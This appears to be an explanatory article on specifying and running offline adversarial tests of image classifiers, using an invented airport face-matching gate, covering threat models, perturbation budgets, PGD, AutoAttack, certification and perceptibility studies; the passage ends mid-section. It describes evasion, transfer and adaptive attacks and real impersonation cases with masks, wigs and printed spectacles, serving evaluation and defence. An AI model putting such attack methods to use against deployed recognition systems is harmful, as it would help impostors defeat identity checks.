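# Offline adversarial evaluation of machine-learning models: specifying perturbation budgets, privacy attacks, and bias and explainability requirements before testing

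## What offline adversarial evaluation is and what must be decided before it

In offline adversarial evaluation, testers run simulated attacks on a trained machine-learning model, using stored or simulated data, before the model is deployed or separately from its live use. For example, they alter photographs until the model misclassifies them, or query the model for information about people whose records were in its training data, and count how often they succeed.

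The count means little on its own because it depends on what the testers let their hypothetical attacker do. A model that holds up under one set of permissions can fail under another. Similarly, testers can't test for fairness before deciding which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. Much of the work therefore comes before the first attack, in specifying how far the attacker may go, what counts as a leak of personal data, which differences between groups are tolerable and what an explanation has to achieve.

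### A face-matching gate and its accuracy

An automatic border gate serves here as an invented example. A traveller lays a passport on a reader, and a camera photographs the traveller's face. A model compares that photograph with the one stored on the passport's chip and gives the pair a similarity score. The gate opens if the score is above a set threshold, and otherwise an officer takes over.

The model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Here the inputs are pairs of photographs, and the classes are "same person" and "different people". Its developers trained it on examples rather than writing rules for comparing faces. They gave a training algorithm many pairs labelled with the right answer, and the algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The developers then ran the model on pairs not used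 in training. The share it classified correctly is its test accuracy.

That figure can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% at detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Likewise, if one traveller in 10,000 carries somebody else's passport, a gate that opens for everyone is right 99.99% of the time.

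Border authorities avoid this problem by counting the two kinds of error separately. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets accuracy limits for the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of short-stay visitors from outside the bloc. When face verification is set to wrongly accept 5 in 10,000 impostor attempts, it must wrongly reject fewer than 1 in 100 genuine attempts. This is a much better specification than accuracy alone, but it doesn't test deliberate impersonation. To measure false matches, the system compares a traveller's face with those of other people drawn at random from the database, none of whom has tried to look like the traveller.

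Random testing can miss failures that an attacker would find. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a single failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker who can steer towards the failure doesn't need a billion tries. Carlini and colleagues add that deliberate changes to the input can often reduce a model with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. Ordinary test accuracy is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, so it doesn't measure how a model performs on inputs an attacker has chosen.

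### Offline tests, monitoring and red teaming

Offline tests are practical because a model's failure does no real harm, such as letting the wrong person across a border, and because testers can run the identical attack on two competing models, or on the same model after a repair. Their weakness is the data they use. In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, a survey of how organisations run machine-learning models, Bayram and Ahmed (2024) warn that a solution developed offline may not meet real-world requirements, and they treat continuous monitoring as essential for detecting declining performance.

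Monitoring means measuring the system while it is in use. The Entry/Exit System does this at least monthly, on data from actual crossings. Monitoring can detect a worn camera or a change in who travels, which no stored dataset will show, but it is poor at detecting a successful attack. In a note to its formulas, the European Commission acknowledges that the genuine comparisons are only "assumed" to be genuine, since an impostor may be among them. An impostor who fooled everyone would be counted as a genuine traveller.

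In live red teaming, people act as opponents and attack the running system in any way they can think of, such as wearing a silicone mask, using a borrowed passport or taking advantage of a distracted officer. They can find weaknesses that no one thought to list, but their results are harder to repeat or compare because the next team will have other ideas.

The EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, treats the stages of evaluation separately. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which covers risk management, providers must test a high-risk system before it reaches the market. They may also test it in real-world conditions, and they use data from monitoring it after the sale to reassess its risks.

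### The threat model

The claim "the gate is secure" can be tested only with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. The result depends on how much freedom the attacker has, since one who can rewrite a model's parameters can defeat any model and one who can do nothing can defeat none. Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness claims need a threat model to be properly falsifiable, because without one they are either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

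The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. In an example from the same paper, makers of malware detectors may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The owners of the gate will probably worry most about a person who wants to pass as one specific passport holder. They will worry less about someone who only wants the gate to reject honest travellers, unless they fear a deliberate attempt to bring the arrivals hall to a standstill.

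The permitted actions depend on what the attacker can control. A traveller controls make-up, glasses and hair, and perhaps the photograph on the passport application, but can't alter the image after the camera has taken it without access to the gate's electronics. If the attacker can change an input, the specification also needs a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget. Testers can then report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack they tried within that budget.

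Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to an image would move the similarity score, make the most useful change, and repeat. An engineer at the gate's supplier could do this, and so could anyone else if the supplier had built on a freely downloadable model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score or just whether the gate opens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker couldn't make that many attempts at a gate with an officer beside it, but could easily do so online if the supplier sells the same model as an online service. Attackers can also train a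 substitute model, develop a white-box attack on it, and use the result against the real target. Grey-box attacks lie in between, as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

The owners must decide which attacker to assume. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may still keep a secret, such as a key, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues assume this stronger attacker because a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, while the reverse is not true. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, so a white-box test may be harsher than anything the gate will meet. That is a reason to report both results, but a weak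 reason to skip the white-box test, since Vassilev and colleagues also report that one research team got past 13 published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must defeat.

A threat model also limits what the attacker may do. If a supplier claims that a gate is robust against printed glasses and a tester gets through in a full mask, the tester has learned something important about the gate's usefulness but has not refuted the claim. However, a supplier can make almost any claim true by setting these limits narrowly enough, so the limits need their own justification.

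### Kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Owners can use it as a checklist to avoid overlooking a whole family of attacks. For models that classify or predict, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The three goals are to disrupt the service's availability, violate its integrity (make it give wrong answers) and compromise privacy.

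Evasion is an integrity attack on a finished model, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. Privacy attacks also target a finished model, but the attacker seeks information, often using only ordinary queries. Membership inference reveals whether a given person's record was in the training data. Attribute inference recovers a missing sensitive value in a partly known record, and property inference recovers a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records from one group. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training, happens earlier and requires different tests.

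The documented evasion attacks are cruder than the research literature suggests. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the American identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification by people who used masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without using optimisation.

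These are only the attempts that somebody noticed, so subtler methods may also be in use. In the laboratory, researchers have misled face recognition with glasses frames printed with a pattern computed to fool it. A sensible threat model for the gate includes both the wig and the glasses.

### Requirements that need no attacker

The gate can also cause harm when no one is attacking it. It may turn away older travellers three times as often as younger ones, or reject someone without the officer at the desk being able to tell why. A bias requirement specifies a measure of difference between groups, the groups it covers and the largest difference allowed. An explainability requirement specifies who needs an explanation, for what purpose, and the test the explanation must pass.

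Bias and explainability are not security matters, but a team needs to set requirements for them before testing because meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Vassilev and colleagues note that a model optimised for robustness may lose accuracy and treat groups less evenly. They also list trade-offs between explainability and robustness and between privacy and fairness, and recommend measuring these properties together whenever someone proposes a new defence. If a fix halves the success of impostors but doubles the rejections of one group, the team can judge whether it is an improvement only if it decided beforehand how much of each it would accept.

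Testers also need to collect the right data before testing starts. To compare age groups, for example, they need photographs of enough people in each group, labelled with their ages. A team that picks its fairness measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look good. The AI Act text published by the European Commission guards against this by requiring tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It also directs providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact.

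### Who decides

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that choosing metrics, weighing them against each other, measuring them and setting thresholds are value judgements as well as technical steps, and that which models count as "accurate enough" depends on these choices. If they are right, as the melanoma case strongly suggests, the specification is too important to leave to whoever runs the tests.

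The developers know what the model can do and which attacks are feasible, but they also want it to pass. The system's owner, here the border agency, knows the arrivals hall and answers for the consequences, so it should choose which errors to tolerate. Testers turn these choices into attacks and measurements, and should say when a requirement is too vague to test. Travellers bear the errors but seldom have a say, so the owner has to ask them or people who can speak for them. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), from the US Defense Department's artificial-intelligence office (CDAO), lists a broad group to whom testers owe justified confidence, which includes soldiers, commanders, programme managers, regulators, taxpayers and allies, but not the people whom a system might misidentify.

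Regulators mostly check the reasoning behind numerical limits and leave others to set them, so an owner who waits for an official number may wait a long time. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems and document how they did it. Some must go through an independent "notified body", and national market surveillance authorities can investigate and fine providers after the sale. (A gate that only compares travellers with their own passports may fall outside the high-risk list, which is a question for the agency's lawyers.) European standards bodies are drafting technical standards for accuracy and robustness, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect these to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because they say it depends too much on the application.

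These decisions need to be written down because the people involved often mean different things by "security". Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Many mixed up attacks on models with ordinary computer security, sometimes moving from evasion to cryptographic keys in the same sentence. Of the 14 who listed their company's goals for machine learning, 13 named performance, 7 privacy, 6 explainability, 6 security and 4 fairness. The sample is small, some years old and includes no large firms, because two multinationals refused to take part. The results still suggest what a team will test for if nobody specifies the requirements.

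### What the gate's owners must answer

Before any testing starts, the border agency should have written answers to these questions:

- Who might attack the gate, and what would they gain?
- Does the attacker have the model, a copy of the software to practise on, or only the gate itself?
- What can the attacker change (face, passport photograph, digital image), and by how much?
- Whose photographs trained the model, and what could someone learn about those people by querying it? How much of that is tolerable?
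- Between which groups of travellers will the testers compare errors, which errors, and how large a gap is acceptable?
- Who needs an explanation of a rejection, and what should that person be able to do with it?
- Which cameras, lighting and distances must the test data represent?
- What result counts as a pass, over how many attempts, and who has the authority to accept it?

The answers can settle the verdict before the model has processed a single photograph. Suppose the agency allows at most 5 false matches in 10,000 impostor attempts, and tests one and the same model twice, with these invented results:

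| Who the impostors are | False matches in 10,000 attempts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Other travellers, drawn at random | 4 | Pass |
| People in printed spectacles, designed with full knowledge of the model | 900 | Fail |

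## The perturbation budget and how worst-case performance is measured

The impostors in printed spectacles got through because the testers let them choose what the camera would photograph. When the attacker alters a digital image instead, testers can specify exactly which changes are allowed. For each original input, the perturbation budget is the set of all altered versions the attacker may submit. A model is robust on that input if it gives the right answer for everything in the set.

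### Measuring the size of a change

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in all, and testers usually scale each one to lie between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the budget around an image x as

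{ z : d(x, z) ≤ ε, with every value of z between 0 and 1 }

where d is a distance and ε is the largest distance allowed. For images, d is usually one of the Lp norms, which are different ways of boiling a long list of changes down to one number. The table applies four of them to the same alteration, a change of 8/255 in every value. (Image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so this is a change of eight steps.)

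| Norm | What it measures | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest change to any one value | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| L0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 150,528 |

The L2 length of the small image's perturbation is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072. The larger image has 49 times as many values, so its perturbation has seven times the L2 length, although it looks equally faint.

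A report that gives only "ε = 0.5" gives almost no information about the attack's strength, because that depends on the norm and the image size. Under L∞, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. Under L2 on a 32×32 image, the same budget allows a change of about 2.3 brightness steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. On a 224×224 image, it allows a third of a step, which is too small for the file format to record.

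The norm also determines what kind of changes an attack can make. An L∞ budget permits a small change to every value, while an L0 budget permits changes of any size to a few values. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for inputs made of yes-or-no features, which can't be changed by a small amount. Printed spectacles, which greatly alter a small part of the face, are closer to an L0 attack than to an L∞ one.

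An L1 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker spread or concentrate it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much this freedom matters by capping the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change typically fell by 80%. Results varied more for models trained to resist attack, so an owner who cares about both the total change and the largest single change should set a limit on each.

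None of these norms describes what a traveller can do at a border gate. Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp budgets are a very limited match for real threats, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Passing such a test doesn't show that a model will withstand realistic changes.

### Robust accuracy as a worst case

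For a fixed set, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the right answer on every member of the set. The unaltered input is a member, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Some papers report the attack success rate instead, often counting only images the model classified correctly before the attack. A model with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of about 21% on that count, not 26%, so readers need to know which denominator the testers used. Carlini and colleagues also give two alternatives to counting errors within a budget: the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause within the budget, and the average size of the smallest change that causes an error.

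Testers can't find the worst case by trying every allowed image. At 8/255, each value of a 32×32 color image can take up to 17 levels (the original, eight above and eight below), which gives roughly 10^3,780 possible images. Testers have to search this set instead, and the score depends partly on how well they search.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it central to both attack and defence. It needs white-box access because it uses the gradient, a list stating how fast the model's loss would rise with each input value. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

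1. Start from a random point inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step, α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Clip any value that has gone outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps 100 times, and then start again from other random points.

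In symbols, with y for the correct class, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient, each round is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

Suppose one value starts at level 100 out of 255, so a budget of eight levels lets it range from 92 to 108. A random start puts it at 105, and the step is two levels. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108. The other 3,071 values change at the same time, each according to its own gradient. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is within ε.

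The projection has to happen in every round. When Shirian and colleagues ran an attack without their cap and trimmed the result afterwards, its success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower than when they enforced the cap throughout. Trimming at the end removes part of the change after the search has finished, when it can no longer be made up for elsewhere.

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it, because its inventors never meant it as a strong test and many defences that withstand it almost perfectly are still easy to fool with other attacks.

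Mądry and colleagues also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which attacks each training image and then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked version. The aim is to minimise the average of the worst loss within the budget. To check whether PGD came close to that worst loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. That conjecture has held up fairly well for their own models. Croce and Hein later re-tested one with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, and lowered that figure only to 44.04%.

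### AutoAttack

Other defences did much worse under re-testing. One reason was the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient is almost exactly 0, and the computer may round it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying the model's internal scores by a large constant, which doesn't change its decisions. For one model that Croce and Hein examined, accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs, 79.67% under an attack using cross-entropy, and 40.22% under better attacks.

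PGD's fixed step size was another weakness, since a poor choice can stall the search well short of the worst case. Croce and Hein's answer to both problems was AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning by the tester:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found.
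- **Targeted APGD with a different loss.** The loss here compares the right class's score with a rival's and divides by a gap between the model's own top scores, so multiplying every score by a constant has no effect. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** This searches for the smallest change that produces an error, and then checks whether that change fits the budget.
- **Square Attack.** This is a black-box attack that makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients. It gets 5,000 queries per image.

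AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD.

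Relying on any single attack in the package would have overestimated the robustness of at least one model. One model kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the targeted one. Even targeted APGD, the most reliable of the four, left one model's accuracy almost 12 points higher than the best attack did.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because an attack may miss images that would fool the model. Further work can only lower it, since any image found to fool the model is a confirmed failure.

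A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps the k largest outputs at each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the input can change which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts the network's behaviour nearby. The defence's paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's test, FAB fooled the model on no images beyond those it already misclassified, while Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%. Counting an image as robust only if it withstood all four attacks gave 18.50%, lower than any single attack achieved, because the attacks succeeded on different images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, now lists the same model at 7.40%, after someone ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

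This is why adaptive attacks are necessary. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), testers should build them once the defence is fully specified, and need new ones if the developers then change it. Two techniques are common. If a defence includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real step forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence behaves randomly, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

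Attempting an adaptive attack is not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences, nearly all of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their own inventors. Many inventors had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that didn't track success, so even a perfect search might have ended on an image that didn't fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones that had failed. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, which limits what any fixed package, including AutoAttack, can do.

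It also leaves an owner with an awkward question, since a tester who reports that an attack failed may just have attacked badly. Carlini and colleagues list symptoms of a broken evaluation, several of which an outsider can check from the results:

- Attack success should rise with the budget, and with a very large budget the model should do no better than guessing. If it still does well, the attack is faulty.
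- Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the search had not finished.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks and random noise, image by image as well as on average. When they don't, the defence is probably hiding its gradients.
- The same attack should succeed against a similar model without the defence.

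The k-winners-take-all model fails the fourth check because Square Attack did better than either gradient-based search. Carlini and colleagues also recommend transfer attacks, which are developed on a substitute model. On RobustBench, a model built on top of an earlier robust one scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once testers added images computed against the earlier model. The list's compilers acknowledge that an evaluation can pass every check and still be wrong. Some of the strongest defences also fail at least one check.

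### Certification and the lower bound

Certification gives a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The tester tries to prove that no image within the budget is misclassified, instead of searching for one that is. One common method starts with the range that each input value may take, works out the range that each output of the first layer could then take, and continues through the network to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer. The calculated ranges are deliberately overestimated, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. Another method, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and derives an L2 guarantee that holds with a stated level of confidence.

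A proof gives a lower bound on a model's worst-case accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between them. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with 32.24% proven accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, a gap of less than half a percentage point. Croce and Hein found a similar case on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where proven accuracy was 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The paper that introduced that model had reported 96.38%, so its attack had been too weak.

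Certified models usually perform worse. The certified CIFAR-10 model has only 44.73% clean accuracy, and many models on the same leaderboard do better under attack than it does on untouched images. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof covers only the particular images tested, so the owner can only estimate from that sample how the model will treat the next traveller's photograph. The proving software needs testing too. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that a benchmark built for this purpose exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

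### The case against a single ε

Even a perfect measurement at one budget can mislead. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences. Twelve gave results for one value of ε only, five gave a few values, and five examined the whole range. Risse and colleagues then compared small CIFAR-10 models produced by four robust training methods. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results were:

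| L∞ budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Wide margins plus adversarial training | Wide margins in several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that researchers normally use for these images, so a supplier could choose the one that makes its product look best without doing anything unusual. The problem is not limited to these models. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier performs better at every budget in the first set and the other performs better at every budget in the second.

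Their remedy is the robustness curve, which shows the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified at each budget ε. Testers can build it by finding the smallest successful change for each image and counting how many of these changes fall below each budget. At ε = 0 the curve gives the ordinary error rate. A sudden change in slope can reveal a model tuned to the test. For two of the datasets, the slope changed at about the budget used in training, possibly because training had pushed the model's errors just past that budget. A curve drawn from attacks gives only a lower bound on the model's error, because the attacks may miss smaller changes that would succeed.

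When two models' curves cross, neither model is better at every budget, so the owner has to decide which budgets matter. The curves show that this choice exists, while a table that reports results only at ε = 8/255 hides it.

### Testing the attacks themselves

All these measurements depend on software that may be faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that tests attacks rather than models. It has run 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack is allowed the same total number of forward and backward passes through the network. The benchmark plots robust accuracy against perturbation budget for each attack, and plots a second curve for the best result that any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's "optimality" depends on the area between the two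 curves, and a score of 100% means that it matched the best result at every budget.

The most worrying result concerns APGD, the core of AutoAttack. One library's version scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, another widely used library, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed or mishandled class labels. A tester who picked the weaker version could report in good faith that a model is robust when it isn't. The specification should therefore name the library and version as well as the attack, and the testers should first run it on a public model whose robust accuracy is known. AttackBench can't detect a weakness that all its attacks share, because it compares each attack only with the best of them.

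### Testing in several norms

Most robust models are trained against one norm, and the protection may not carry over to others. Talluri tested ten L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks. Their average score across norms was 12.3 points below their L∞ score, and their score in the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. (The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst, but the results put that gap at 11.2.) The models consistently scored lowest under L1. This makes sense because an L1 budget of 10 lets an attacker switch ten values from black to full brightness, and training at 8/255 doesn't include changes that large.

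The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the drop depends on how severe the budgets in the other norms are, and no conversion makes budgets in different norms equivalent. Talluri's L2 budgets went up to 2.0. An L∞ change of 8/255 on these images has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the 2.0 budget contains every change the L∞ budget permits and many more. A model's true worst-case accuracy therefore cannot be higher under that L2 budget, and some of the drop may come from the larger budget rather than the different norm. An owner who expects attackers to choose their own type of perturbation should still test several norms and report the worst result, justifying each budget separately.

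### Current scores and their cost

As of April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its developers had added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. An ordinary model on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The best model is a large improvement on Mądry and colleagues' model, which has 44.04% robust accuracy, but it still fails on about a quarter of images under a change that is hard to see. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model's robust accuracy was 42.66%. Neither leaderboard had an entry from later than 2024, so they may understate what developers can now do.

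The second-placed entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows why the leaderboard doesn't rely on AutoAttack alone. The entry uses MeanSparse, a modification that damps small variations in a trained model's internal signals. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that replaced the damping step with a smooth approximation reduced its score to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest score anyone has established and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. It excludes models that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop to reach each answer, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. A supplier whose defence does either can't cite the leaderboard's method to support its robustness claims.

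Robustness also costs clean accuracy, and papers on robust models seldom say how much. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models in RobustBench's four main lists with undefended ones. Gaps are in percentage points:

| Images and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap in clean accuracy to best undefended model | Gap to same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
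| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column better estimates the accuracy lost to robustness itself, since the best undefended models also have newer designs and sometimes far more training data. It is still approximate, because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half the models. Restricting the comparison to exact matches gives average losses of 4 to 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the most robust models lose less than the average, with the top ten 5.9 points behind the best undefended model.

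Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and their consequences mild, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much. A border gate that must keep wrongful rejections below 1 in 100 genuine travellers has little room to lose even four points, so its owners should ask for the clean accuracy of the same model without the defence.

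## How large the budget should be and in what unit

Most of the robust accuracies in the previous section are for an L∞ budget of 8/255, which has become the customary choice. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, also used it for models that answer questions about pictures. A shared budget lets researchers compare results, but it is no reason to expect an attacker to stop at eight steps of brightness.

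People usually defend a limit on one of four grounds: a larger change would be noticeable, would alter the right answer, would take the attacker too much money or effort, or would be physically impossible. These grounds lead to different numbers, often in different units, and for some systems one or more of them gives no limit.

### Changes that nobody notices

The traditional argument for small budgets is that a person should see nothing wrong with the altered image. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on people recruited online. Each viewer saw two photographs for one second each, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second, and had to say whether they were the same. One was an original from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the other was an altered copy. The table gives the share of pairs that viewers called different, for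 four of the seven kinds of attack in the study.

| Kind of change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget of 2, 4 or 8 out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 budget of 2.4, 4.7 or 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Shifting parts of the image slightly | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Viewers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so a result of 7% is not far above the rate of simple mistakes. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, most people noticed no change. At 8/255 about two in five did, which is too many to call the change imperceptible. The study didn't cover the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, for which 8/255 is the standard budget.

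These percentages depend on the viewing conditions. The viewers had only one second, but they could compare the image with the original. An officer inspecting a passport photograph has never seen the unaltered version and would probably miss more changes. A forensic examiner with both files could subtract one from the other and find a change of a single step. A specification that bases its budget on what people can see should therefore state who is looking, for how long, and what they can compare the image with.

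The norms are also a poor guide to what people see. On a 224×224 image, an L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 12.2, yet viewers noticed such changes less often than L2 changes limited to 9.4. Robustness to changes in one norm may not extend to changes in another that people find equally faint. A model that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy under L∞ changes that 11% of viewers had noticed, but only 3.7% under L2 changes that 12% had noticed. If the limit is meant to keep changes invisible, a test in one norm covers only some of the changes an attacker may make.

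Their alternative runs both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the internal signals they produce. Across the attacks in the study, this distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of viewers who noticed a change. An attack limited by it reduced even the most robust model they tested on these photographs to 2.4% accuracy. However, viewers noticed 27% of the changes that this attack made at the same setting, so the attacker could make larger changes than the word "imperceptible" suggests.

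A perturbation also does not need to be invisible if nobody is looking, as at an unattended border gate. Where an officer is present, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious, which allows much larger changes. For example, the officer may see a traveller's printed spectacles and think nothing of them.

### Changes that leave the right answer the same

A photograph of a cat with an obvious sticker on it still shows a cat, so the budget can include visible changes as long as people would still give the original answer. Beyond that point, an answer counted as an error may correctly describe the new image.

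The standard CIFAR-10 budget already crosses this line for some images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the model that tops RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. AutoAttack made the model misclassify altered versions of 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified those altered images and then the originals. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images.

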